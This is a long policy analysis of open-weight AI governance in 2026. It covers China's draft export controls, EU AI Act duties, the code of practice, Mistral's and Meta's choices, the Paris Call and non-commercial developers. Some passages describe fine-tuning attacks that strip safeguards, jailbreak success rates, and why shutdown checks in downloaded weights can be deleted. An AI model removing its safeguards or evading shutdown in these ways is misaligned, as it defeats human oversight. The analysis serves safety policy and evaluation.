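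Rong lists three Chinese models above the size limit: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is not among them, but its ranking would meet the third condition. The labels don't affect weights that are already public, because the ministries exempt technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it is not exempt.

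The ministries would also restrict models that are trained on China's "important data" and then offered as a service. They would ban the export of models of any size trained on its "core data", a category in Chinese law for information that bears on national security and other vital interests. They would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities.

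The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained how the rules would apply to different ways of offering a model abroad. Xinhua's news site carries the ministry's question-and-answer text as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (新华网, 2026).

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, web page or online software service | Not a technology export |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Not a technology export |
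| The developer publishes the weights | Export with an automatic licence |
| The weights are already public | Outside the rules |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export that can qualify for an automatic licence |
| The developer installs the model on other companies' servers abroad | Export that needs a licence |

The spokesperson said that companies with an automatic licence could basically export as soon as they had filed. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin, confirms the two-trillion limit and the automatic licences for future open releases. This quick route probably does not extend to banned technology, for which no licence exists. If so, a developer that had trained a model on core data could not publish it.

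The Chinese draft excludes APIs and covers the transfer of the underlying technology, which makes sense for a country worried about losing that technology. Washington's June order against Anthropic, by contrast, restricted access to a hosted service. According to Reuters, the order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

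#### Registration before export

The licences are only part of the draft, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports a listed technology. The requirement mainly covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, and passing control of the company that owns it to a foreigner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Publishing weights isn't named as a case, but a licence such as MIT allows people abroad to use the model, so it probably counts as licensing for use abroad.

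DeepSeek seems to have understood the rule this way. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published an explanation of the draft, *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. According to the post, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and then gone ahead with open release and overseas licensing. DeepSeek named V4 Pro 0813 after its release date, 13 August. If it did the same with V4.1 Flash 1017, that model came out on 17 October, the day after the announcement, and was probably the DeepSeek release described in the post.

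English-language coverage made the registration sound more like permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translates the post to say that the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese text describes a completed registration, and the ministry's announcement includes no step where officials approve or refuse a registration. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, so the account relies on the state-affiliated post.

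No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, three weeks after the comment period closed. Until one takes effect, developers must keep registering but do not need the new licence.

### A gate, or an easing of the rules?

Some readers think the draft could one day let the state block open releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as the latest move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing wants to keep control over how the technology leaves the country, but doesn't want to stop Chinese models from spreading.

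Chinese state-linked commentators say the export rules have been eased, or at least clarified. The account Yuyuan Tantian stresses that most AI technology will remain free to export and that companies will no longer have to guess where the limits are. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had changed several AI items since the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

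The disagreement is partly about what to compare the draft with. An automatic licence is generous compared with the limits on the most advanced open models that officials reportedly considered in the July talks, and the companies that attended probably helped to secure it. But it is still a new requirement, because in practice Chinese developers had been publishing weights without asking for any export licence.

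The gate reading seems more accurate over the long term. Once the catalogue lists the most capable models as restricted technology, the ministry can slow or stop open releases by ending the automatic treatment or by moving an item from the restricted list to the banned one. The ministry has promised to keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops. It would not need a new law or agreement with the companies, and it would already know from their registrations what they planned to release.

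The easing interpretation fits the present better. The first two companies known to have registered appear to have released their models within days, and nothing suggests that officials have used the draft to block an open release. Webster notes that open models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, bring business to China's cloud companies and challenge the high prices of their American competitors. The government would lose some of these benefits each time it held back a strong model.

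### Why the state can bind developers

The ministries act under China's Foreign Trade Law, so their rules apply to every exporter in the country, including Zhipu, which signed a voluntary pledge in Seoul, and DeepSeek, which did not. A company risks penalties and its ability to do business if it defies the commerce ministry, whereas breaking a voluntary pledge puts its reputation at risk.

A common rule also removes one of the strongest excuses for abandoning a pledge. If DeepSeek alone withheld a dangerous model, Alibaba or Moonshot could publish an equivalent one and win DeepSeek's users. A government ban on releasing such models would prevent Chinese developers from losing ground to one another in this way, although foreign competitors could still benefit.

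The Chinese government has intervened in the sale of an AI company even after the company left the country. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again. If the government could reverse that purchase, it could surely delay the release of model weights by DeepSeek, which has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

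Even so, the state can no more recall published weights than a developer can, so its gate works only before release.

### Safety or national advantage

The power to stop a release reduces risk only if officials use it on dangerous models, and the draft contains conflicting evidence about whether they would.

The ministry's stated reasons include safety. Its spokesperson said that technology for generating malicious code could harm China and humanity if non-state actors acquired it, and that the government wanted AI to remain under human control. The ban on exporting that technology fits this reason well, as does one of the catalogue's biomedical bans, which covers technology related to disease-causing microbes.

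The three conditions for large models fit a safety aim much less well. A model that drops out of the global top ten becomes less valuable to a competitor but no less dangerous. The spokesperson also said that the ministries would remove technologies that were no longer advanced from the catalogue. This is sensible if the aim is to protect an industrial lead, but an old model that can help someone produce a pathogen is still a safety problem.

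A developer that trained a 30-billion-parameter model on public biology papers could publish it without a licence, even if the model gave substantial help to someone planning an attack, because it would meet none of the three conditions. A harmless translation model with 2.5 trillion parameters would need a licence. Size and computing power can be rough signs that a model should be tested, and safety laws also use them this way, but here they trigger a licence requirement instead of a test.

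According to China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部), companies mainly use the registration form to provide details of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. The ministry does not list safety test results among these details, so officials reviewing the form would not learn whether the technology could help someone attack a power grid.

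The draft's rules on open release also suggest that preventing misuse is not the government's main concern. Publishing a model's weights gets an automatic licence, while installing the same model for one known foreign customer can require an ordinary one. A regulator concerned mainly with misuse would probably reverse this, because publishing weights is the least reversible way to send a model abroad. The government says it wants to support open-source innovation, which is a legitimate aim but a different one from preventing misuse.

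The spokesperson's remarks leave unclear how broadly officials will interpret the ban on malicious-code technology. It may cover only specialised tools, which would leave out the most capable general models. If it also covers any general model that can write and adapt malware well, it could become a strict safety limit on open releases, because nobody can get a licence for a banned export.

An agreement that relied on China's export controls would therefore need to add a safety condition to them. One option is the legal experts' middle tier, with a security review for advanced models. The ministry could also keep the automatic licence but require developers to submit test results for the unfiltered weights before receiving it. DeepSeek's December policy already provides for such tests, so the extra burden would be small for at least one company.

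### Links to Western agreements

Zhipu's signature in Seoul is still the only formal link between these three companies and an agreement that Western governments organised. That link has weakened as those governments have moved on to new texts, in Washington and Paris, that have no Chinese signatories.

Talks between governments have produced little about model releases. China joined the United States, Britain and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these created any duty for companies that publish language models.

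China presents CnAISDA as a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, so it could become a channel for technical exchange. The institutes could compare test methods with it without settling any political dispute. But CnAISDA is a network of research bodies and cannot promise anything on behalf of Alibaba or DeepSeek. Concordia AI may be more useful in practice, because it works with Chinese developers and publishes assessments that foreign readers can check.

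Beijing is also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. In the draft export rules, the government promises extra support for technology exports among members when these serve joint rule-making or help members build AI capacity. The commerce ministry says it wants to cooperate with all countries on the risks of AI proliferation and loss of control, on the basis of mutual respect. If Western governments want Chinese developers in an agreement, Beijing may prefer to negotiate through the new organization.

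Open weights let outsiders examine a model without negotiating access. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's cyber capabilities in July 2026 without a treaty or any pledge from Moonshot, but their findings came too late to affect the model's release.

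## Why did Mistral sign the EU code of practice when Meta refused?

Mistral probably signed because it sells AI to European companies and governments, which value a supplier that follows European rules. Meta had little to sell them in July 2025, so it had less to gain from signing. Releasing open weights does not explain Meta's refusal, since several other companies that release them also signed. The choice mattered less than the public argument suggested, because the EU AI Act binds Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek whether or not they sign.

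### Duties under the AI Act

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It places duties on the "provider", the company that puts a model on the EU market. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, uploading weights to a public repository can count as putting a model on the market, so a developer in California or Hangzhou can be a provider without an office in Europe.

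| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

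As Constantin notes, the open-source exemption covers only part of Article 53, which contains the first four duties in the table. The reasoning is that a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use has already disclosed much of what the documentation would contain.

That reasoning does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, because publishing such a model makes it easier to study but no less dangerous. The Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) also state that compliance measures may be harder to apply after an open release, and give this as a reason to notify the authorities early.

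The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft export rules. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model should not be classified as a systemic risk. The Commission can also give that classification to a model trained with less computing power.

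Some well-known open models are above the limit and others are below it. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion fragments of text. At six operations per parameter per fragment, that comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the limit. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1, with 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion fragments. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit. R1, which caused more alarm in 2025 than any other open-weight model, also had an MIT licence, so it probably qualified for the exemption.

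### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, while for Meta, with revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, it would be roughly $6 billion.

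The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but with open weights the order would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. The Act does not require providers to get approval before releasing a model, so the Commission would have to act quickly to prevent a dangerous release.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028. None of the eight changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) postpones the duties of model providers or widens the open-source exemption. The law also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would include a Meta assistant running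 on Muse Spark. A bank's product built on a downloaded model would normally remain under national authorities' supervision.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No model provider seems to have been fined by early December. The procedure for fines is not yet settled. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limitation period, up to a maximum of ten years.

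### Does Muse Spark Open qualify for the exemption?

Muse Spark Open almost certainly does not qualify, for two separate reasons.

One problem is Meta's licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a free and open-source licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. It can require credit, as Meta does with its "Built with Muse" label, and include some narrow safety restrictions, so parts of Meta's acceptable use policy might pass. But the guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain scale or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. Meta's revenue limit is hard to reconcile with either rule.

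The other reason is the model's capability. With 42 billion active parameters, Muse Spark Open would cross 10^25 operations after training on about 40 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta used for one of its Llama 4 models in 2025. Reinforcement learning would add to the total. Even if Meta stayed below that limit, the Commission could designate the model based on its capabilities. Changing the licence to Apache 2.0 would therefore not be enough. The smaller Muse Glimmer has a good claim to the exemption.

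### How the code treats open weights

The code has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. A small developer can sign the whole code and have no obligations under that chapter until it builds such a model.

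The chapter names four risks that every provider within its scope must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Before publishing weights, a signatory must:

- write a safety framework that defines the levels of risk it will accept, and give it to the AI Office;
- test the model with methods as strong as those a realistic attacker would use;
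- bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions;
- add safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable;
- send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or shortly afterwards if it has a good reason for the delay.

For an open-weight developer, the code's most demanding provision is that safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and suit the way the company plans to release the model. Trained refusals alone would hardly meet this standard for a dangerous open model. One safeguard the code suggests is staged access, which can include keeping the weights private at first.

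After release, a signatory has to keep monitoring the model, update its report and tell the authorities about serious incidents. Reporting deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms, counted from when the company learns its model was involved. An open-weight developer will often learn of an incident late or not at all. The code allows for this by including monitoring methods that need no access to users' requests, such as watching public forums and software repositories. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends once they are public.

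Özcan and colleagues conclude that the code directs open-weight developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models. This is a sensible division, but each signatory still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Meta's own framework has the same weakness, though signatories give their reasoning to the AI Office, which can challenge it.

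### How developers responded

| Developer | Response to the code | Publishes language-model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Signed all three chapters | Yes |
| IBM | Signed all three chapters | Yes |
| Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters | Some models |
| Anthropic | Signed all three chapters | No |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Some older models |
| Meta | Refused | Yes |
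| Nvidia | Not on the Commission's list | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot | Not on the Commission's list | Yes |

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code, eight days after the Commission published it. He wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. Meta complained that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" (Kroet, 2025). Kaplan warned that overreach would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European companies that build on them. He did not mention open weights, although they would have been an obvious ground for objection.

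xAI gave a more limited objection two weeks later. It said it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter, but called the copyright provisions a clear overreach and said other parts of the Act and code would harm innovation. Google signed everything while warning that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe.

Chinese developers do not seem to have explained why they didn't sign the code. Alibaba and DeepSeek have made similar promises about testing in China, so they can hardly object to such commitments in principle. They may see little benefit in reporting to a foreign regulator, or may worry about how the Chinese government would react, but there is no good public evidence for either explanation.

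### Testing the explanations

Mistral is a French company that presents itself as Europe's alternative to American AI, so refusing a European code would have been awkward. Nationality may also help explain why no Chinese company is on the list, but it does not explain Meta's refusal, since most of the large signatories are American. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation made refusing politically easier for Meta, but it did the same for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which signed.

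Model size doesn't explain the difference either. The safety chapter places no duties on small developers, which makes signing easy for some of the European start-ups on the list. Meta had already trained a model well above the limit, so it would have faced duties, but so did Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed.

Many signatories shared Meta's low opinion of the rules. In early July 2025, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and the heads of more than 40 other European companies signed a letter asking the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years. Mistral had already committed to the code when Kaplan cited that letter in support of Meta's refusal. In a later policy paper, Mistral still complained that "regulatory overlap creates legal quagmires". Meta's legal objections may be sincere, but companies with similar objections signed. Meta could also have signed only the safety chapter,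 as xAI did, so a dispute over copyright alone cannot explain its decision.

The business explanation fits best. Signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply with the law. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi adds that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits are worth most to a company whose customers ask about legal risk before they buy.

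Mistral depends on customers who want control over the AI they use. Its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* describes regional services and plans for up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030 to give businesses and countries that control. A bank or ministry that buys from Mistral partly to stay under European law would reasonably expect it to sign a European code. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI also sell AI to European businesses, whereas in July 2025 Meta earned its money from advertising and gave its models away.

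The business explanation has two weak points. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe and has not signed. Meta began selling access to its models in 2026, so its incentives now look more like Google's, but it is still not on the European Commission's list of signatories. The Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline for signing, so if business reasons are decisive, Meta may still sign as it wins more European customers. If it does not, its hostility to the rules probably mattered more than this explanation suggests.

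### What Meta must still do

Meta has the same legal duties as Mistral for a comparable model. For Muse Spark Open, these almost certainly include documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training content, and the testing and incident reporting required for models with systemic risk. By refusing to sign the code, Meta gave up only a ready-made way to show that it complies.

The Commission's guidelines suggest that companies outside the code compare their measures with the code's and explain the differences. They also warn that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The same applies to xAI for transparency and copyright.

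A company can also try to keep a model out of Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights to its multimodal models from individuals and companies based in the EU. This barrier was only legal, so anyone in Europe could still obtain a copy from someone else. The restriction also deprived European developers of the benefits Meta usually claims for open release.

### Mistral's safety record

Mistral has signed more international safety agreements than most open-weight developers but has published much less than Meta about how it keeps them. In Seoul, Mistral promised to publish a safety framework. Five months after the deadline, Özcan and colleagues found that it had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no tests of dangerous capabilities. A year later, the Future of Life Institute, which gave Mistral the lowest score in its index, was still asking for a full framework.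 Mistral seems not to have published one since.

The code could have changed this without outsiders noticing. Signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office and have to publish a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral may therefore have given the AI Office a framework that the public cannot read, which would satisfy the code but not the promise Mistral made in Seoul.

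Mistral Large 4 is the best test so far of how Mistral handles the open release of a powerful model. The company opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 and said it would release the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with less moderation and stronger cyber capabilities. On 29 October, Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported a release that matches the promised one in timing and emphasis on cybersecurity.

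This was a form of staged access, and giving testers a less restricted version was good practice. But before the testers had finished, Mistral announced when it would publish the weights. Like Meta with Muse Spark 1.2, Mistral would have had to back out publicly if the testers had found something serious. Three weeks is also a short time to examine a model with a trillion parameters.

Mistral reports that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set drawn from security competitions. It also scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then fixing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero on that test because they refused the task. Mistral presents Large 4's result as an advantage for defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it. That is a fair point, but the same ability helps attackers, and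 the code requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess it.

Large 4 probably falls into that category. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip delivered about 10^15 useful operations per second, a plausible rate for this hardware, the cluster would have reached 10^25 operations in about a month. Unless training was unusually short, Mistral should have notified the Commission and sent it a report on the model. The code may have required little of Mistral when it signed in 2025, but with Large 4 the company faces the full set of duties.

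### The Paris Call

Mistral made further promises on 9 November 2026, when it signed the Paris Call. The list of signatories changed over the first two days. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and the French group SaferAI. It describes the text as open to new endorsements. The copy that Government.nl published the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, although the United States did not sign.

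Cohere and Black Forest Labs, which also publish weights, signed the code along with Mistral. Although the code warns about the removal of safeguards, it accommodates these companies by also supporting the benefits of open-weight development.

The promise of shutdown mechanisms is hard to apply to downloaded weights, because the user controls the software that runs them. A developer could supply software that regularly asks its servers for permission to continue, but users could delete that check or run the weights with other software. The developer could also train the model to stop on a certain command, but fine-tuning could remove that behaviour. Encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved machines might work better, but then the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

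Mistral cannot turn off a customer's copy of its model, so whoever runs the copy has to provide the off switch. Mistral can help by documenting how to stop the model safely, especially when it operates as an agent with access to other systems. It advertises this lack of control as a benefit, arguing in its announcement of Large 4 that losing access to a model during a cyber incident can itself be a serious security risk. A month later, it signed a declaration that promised shutdown mechanisms. That promise is compatible with its earlier argument only because it is limited to operations within the developer's control.

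The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. This commitment may be a better test of whether Mistral keeps to what it signed. Mistral can publish such findings for any model, open or closed, and doing so would fill the largest gap in its record.

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that helped organise a 2025 call for international red lines, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc. The lack of shared risk limits is a serious weakness, particularly for open releases. If each company sets its own limit, the most permissive developer decides which capabilities become public.

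CeSIA has also pressed for stronger enforcement of the AI Act. In an open letter that Uuk describes, CeSIA, The Future Society and Pour Demain argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used. For example, outsiders can estimate that Mistral Large 4 probably crossed the computing limit, but only Mistral knows the actual figure.

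## Do safety pledges reach universities, nonprofits and state-funded developers?

Safety pledges mostly don't reach these developers. The main agreements are addressed to companies, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi is the only state-funded research institute that signed the Seoul commitments. The gap does little harm today, because anyone who wants to misuse a general-purpose open model can download a much stronger commercial one. It would matter more if public bodies trained models on much larger machines. Their funders could then probably achieve more than an industry pledge, because they can attach conditions to money and computing time.

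### The main developers

| Developer | Recent large model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Main funders | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2, United States | OLMo 3.1 (December 2025) | 32 billion | About 1 × 10^24 | Fund for Science and Technology, US National Science Foundation, Nvidia | Apache 2.0 |
| EleutherAI, United States | Comma v0.1 (2025) | 7 billion | About 8 × 10^22 | Donations and grants | Apache 2.0 |
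| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 1.5 (July 2026) | 70 billion | About 7.6 × 10^24 | Swiss public institutions | Apache 2.0 |
| TII, Abu Dhabi | Falcon-H1 (2025) | 34 billion | About 4 × 10^24 | Abu Dhabi government | TII's own, with an acceptable use policy |
| Institute of Foundation Models, Abu Dhabi | K2-Horizon-375B (September 2026) | 375 billion | Unclear | Abu Dhabi government, through a university | Apache 2.0 |
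| EuroLLM consortium | EuroLLM 22B | 22 billion | About 5 × 10^23 | European Union | Apache 2.0 |

Most of the compute figures are estimates that assume six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, but the Apertus figure starts from the developers' own number. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version, puts training of the 70-billion-parameter model at 6.74 × 10^24 operations, or about 6 million GPU-hours on a public supercomputer. Version 1.5 continued that training on another 2 trillion fragments, which adds roughly 0.8 × 10^24 operations.

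Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started Ai2 in Seattle in 2014. *Introducing Olmicro* describes Ai2's newest language models, five tiny ones with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 released them on 30 November 2026 for researchers with modest hardware. The largest took about a week to train on 128 GPUs. Ai2 built them as a successor to EleutherAI's Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on a standard test of general knowledge. EleutherAI began as a volunteer group and now does more research than model-building. Its research includes filtering dangerous material out of training data.

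Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop the AI model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, according to CSCS (2026). People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by its first anniversary, but *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) found that weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive.

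### Why the pledges miss them

Part of the reason is who gets invited. The Frontier Model Forum is for companies that build frontier models, and the White House pact brought together six executives. Non-commercial developers have a separate forum, the Open-Source LLM Builders Summit, which met most recently in September 2026. EPFL's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* reports that participants at an earlier meeting in Lausanne discussed pooling computing power, sharing training methods and using common evaluation protocols. It does not mention shared danger thresholds or any promise to withhold a model.

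These developers would also give up more than a company would by making such a promise. If Meta decides not to publish a model's weights, it can still sell access to the model. A nonprofit that withholds a model may have little to show for several years of work and a large grant. University researchers also depend on publishing for their careers.

Some funders pay specifically for openness. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million over five years, and Ai2's *NSF OMAI* describes the purpose as developing "truly open AI models" for science. If one of those models turned out to be dangerous, withholding it would conflict with the grant's stated purpose unless the funders agreed to an exception. Public descriptions of the award do not seem to mention such an exception.

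A state-funded institute can still sign a safety pledge, as TII did. AGORA's list of original Seoul signatories includes both TII and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and the UK government confirmed TII's signature when it announced the commitments. TII therefore made the same promises as Meta, Mistral and Zhipu. G42 published a safety framework in February 2025, but TII does not appear to have done so. The Institute of Foundation Models, which has released a much larger model than Falcon-H1, was not among the original signatories. Abu Dhabi's government funds both institutes, so it could extend the Seoul terms to the Institute of Foundation Models without negotiating with anyone else.

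The nonprofit LawZero, which signed the Paris Call, is a smaller exception.

### What full openness adds

The Apertus team publishes much more than its weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) divides full openness into weights, data, code, training recipes and values. The values component is a charter that sets out how the model should behave.

Outsiders can use a model's training data to check whether it learned from copyrighted books, test questions or dangerous biology papers. Nobody outside Meta can do this for Muse Spark Open. Copies of a model saved during training let researchers see when a behaviour first appeared. Ai2 published 1,707 such copies for Olmicro. Ai2 reports that independent researchers have used its releases to find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and passages copied from human writers.

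Full openness also helps people build new models. EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the bases for an open framework for medical models. The Swiss team trained a family of small models on the outputs of its own 8-billion-parameter model. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) estimates that this took between a tenth and a half of the computing power needed for comparable small models.

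A training recipe adds little for an attacker who can already fine-tune the weights, but it can undermine a decision to withhold them. Suppose Ai2 had published everything about OLMo 3 except the weights. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a reasonable rate for an Nvidia H100 chip, repeating the main training run would take about 730,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $1.5 million at $2 an hour. A hobbyist could not afford that, but many companies and any government could. An agreement that covers only weights would therefore leave a gap for fully open developers, who would also need to withhold a dangerous model's data and recipe.

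### How much the gap matters now

For general-purpose models, it matters very little. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models trail other open-weight models. In their test of finding and combining information in very long texts, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 scored 65.9%, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, about an eighth of its size, scored 94.1%. The two were nearly equal at choosing and calling software tools. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are far stronger than that small Qwen model. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

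OLMo is in a similar position. Lambert, who led the later stages of its training, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the work had been influential despite "obviously being far from the frontier in performance". K2-Horizon is harder to classify because it has more than five times as many parameters as Apertus but fewer than half as many as Muse Spark Open.

The difference in computing power is smaller than these results suggest. Training Apertus used more than twice as much computing power as training the base model for DeepSeek's R1, yet R1 was far better at reasoning. DeepSeek had a more efficient design and put more into reinforcement learning, while the Swiss team used only openly available data and honored website owners' opt-out requests. A public team could therefore improve a great deal without more computing power by adopting better methods, many of which Chinese developers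 have published.

This makes the present safety of Apertus somewhat fragile. Its developers write that the main defence against malicious use is the model's limited capability, "rather than alignment". Attacks succeeded 29.1% of the time against the larger Apertus model and 1.6% against Qwen3.5-9B on a set of harmful requests that included human-written jailbreaks. Apertus also correctly answered 56.7% of questions on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, almost the same as Meta's Llama 3.3. Knowing these answers is far from being able to carry out an attack, but the defence will weaken as the model improves.

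The team seems to understand this. Before each release, it manually reviews the model for risks including weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, and the review can block publication. It also strips the refusals out of every candidate model, tests that version too, and gives outside evaluators access to it. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of test, which Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek lacked. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the review is, because the team keeps the criteria secret to avoid helping attackers and provides the review report only on request.

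People who download Apertus from its official page must first accept a use policy, and the team can then send them updates. This makes it easier to reach people who hold old copies, although the licence lets them pass the model on to others.

Specialised scientific models are a more serious gap. The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, so they don't cover a model trained only on DNA, however dangerous it is. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published Evo 2 with its weights, data and code. Arc trained the 40-billion-parameter model on about 9 trillion letters of genetic code. As a precaution, it left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. Later that year, researchers at Arc and Stanford used Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses are harmless to people, but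 the experiment shows that a nonprofit can be at the frontier of a risky field, even though nonprofits that build general-purpose models are well behind the leading developers.

### What would change the answer

Large public computing programmes could give publicly funded developers enough computing power to pass the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The first Apertus report estimated that 4,096 GPUs could train the 70-billion-parameter model in about 90 days. The European Union has announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. If one of them ran a single job for 90 days at the same efficiency, it would complete about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, sixteen times the Act's threshold. Few public bodies would give one project a whole machine for three months, but a quarter of the machine would still reach about four times the threshold in that time.

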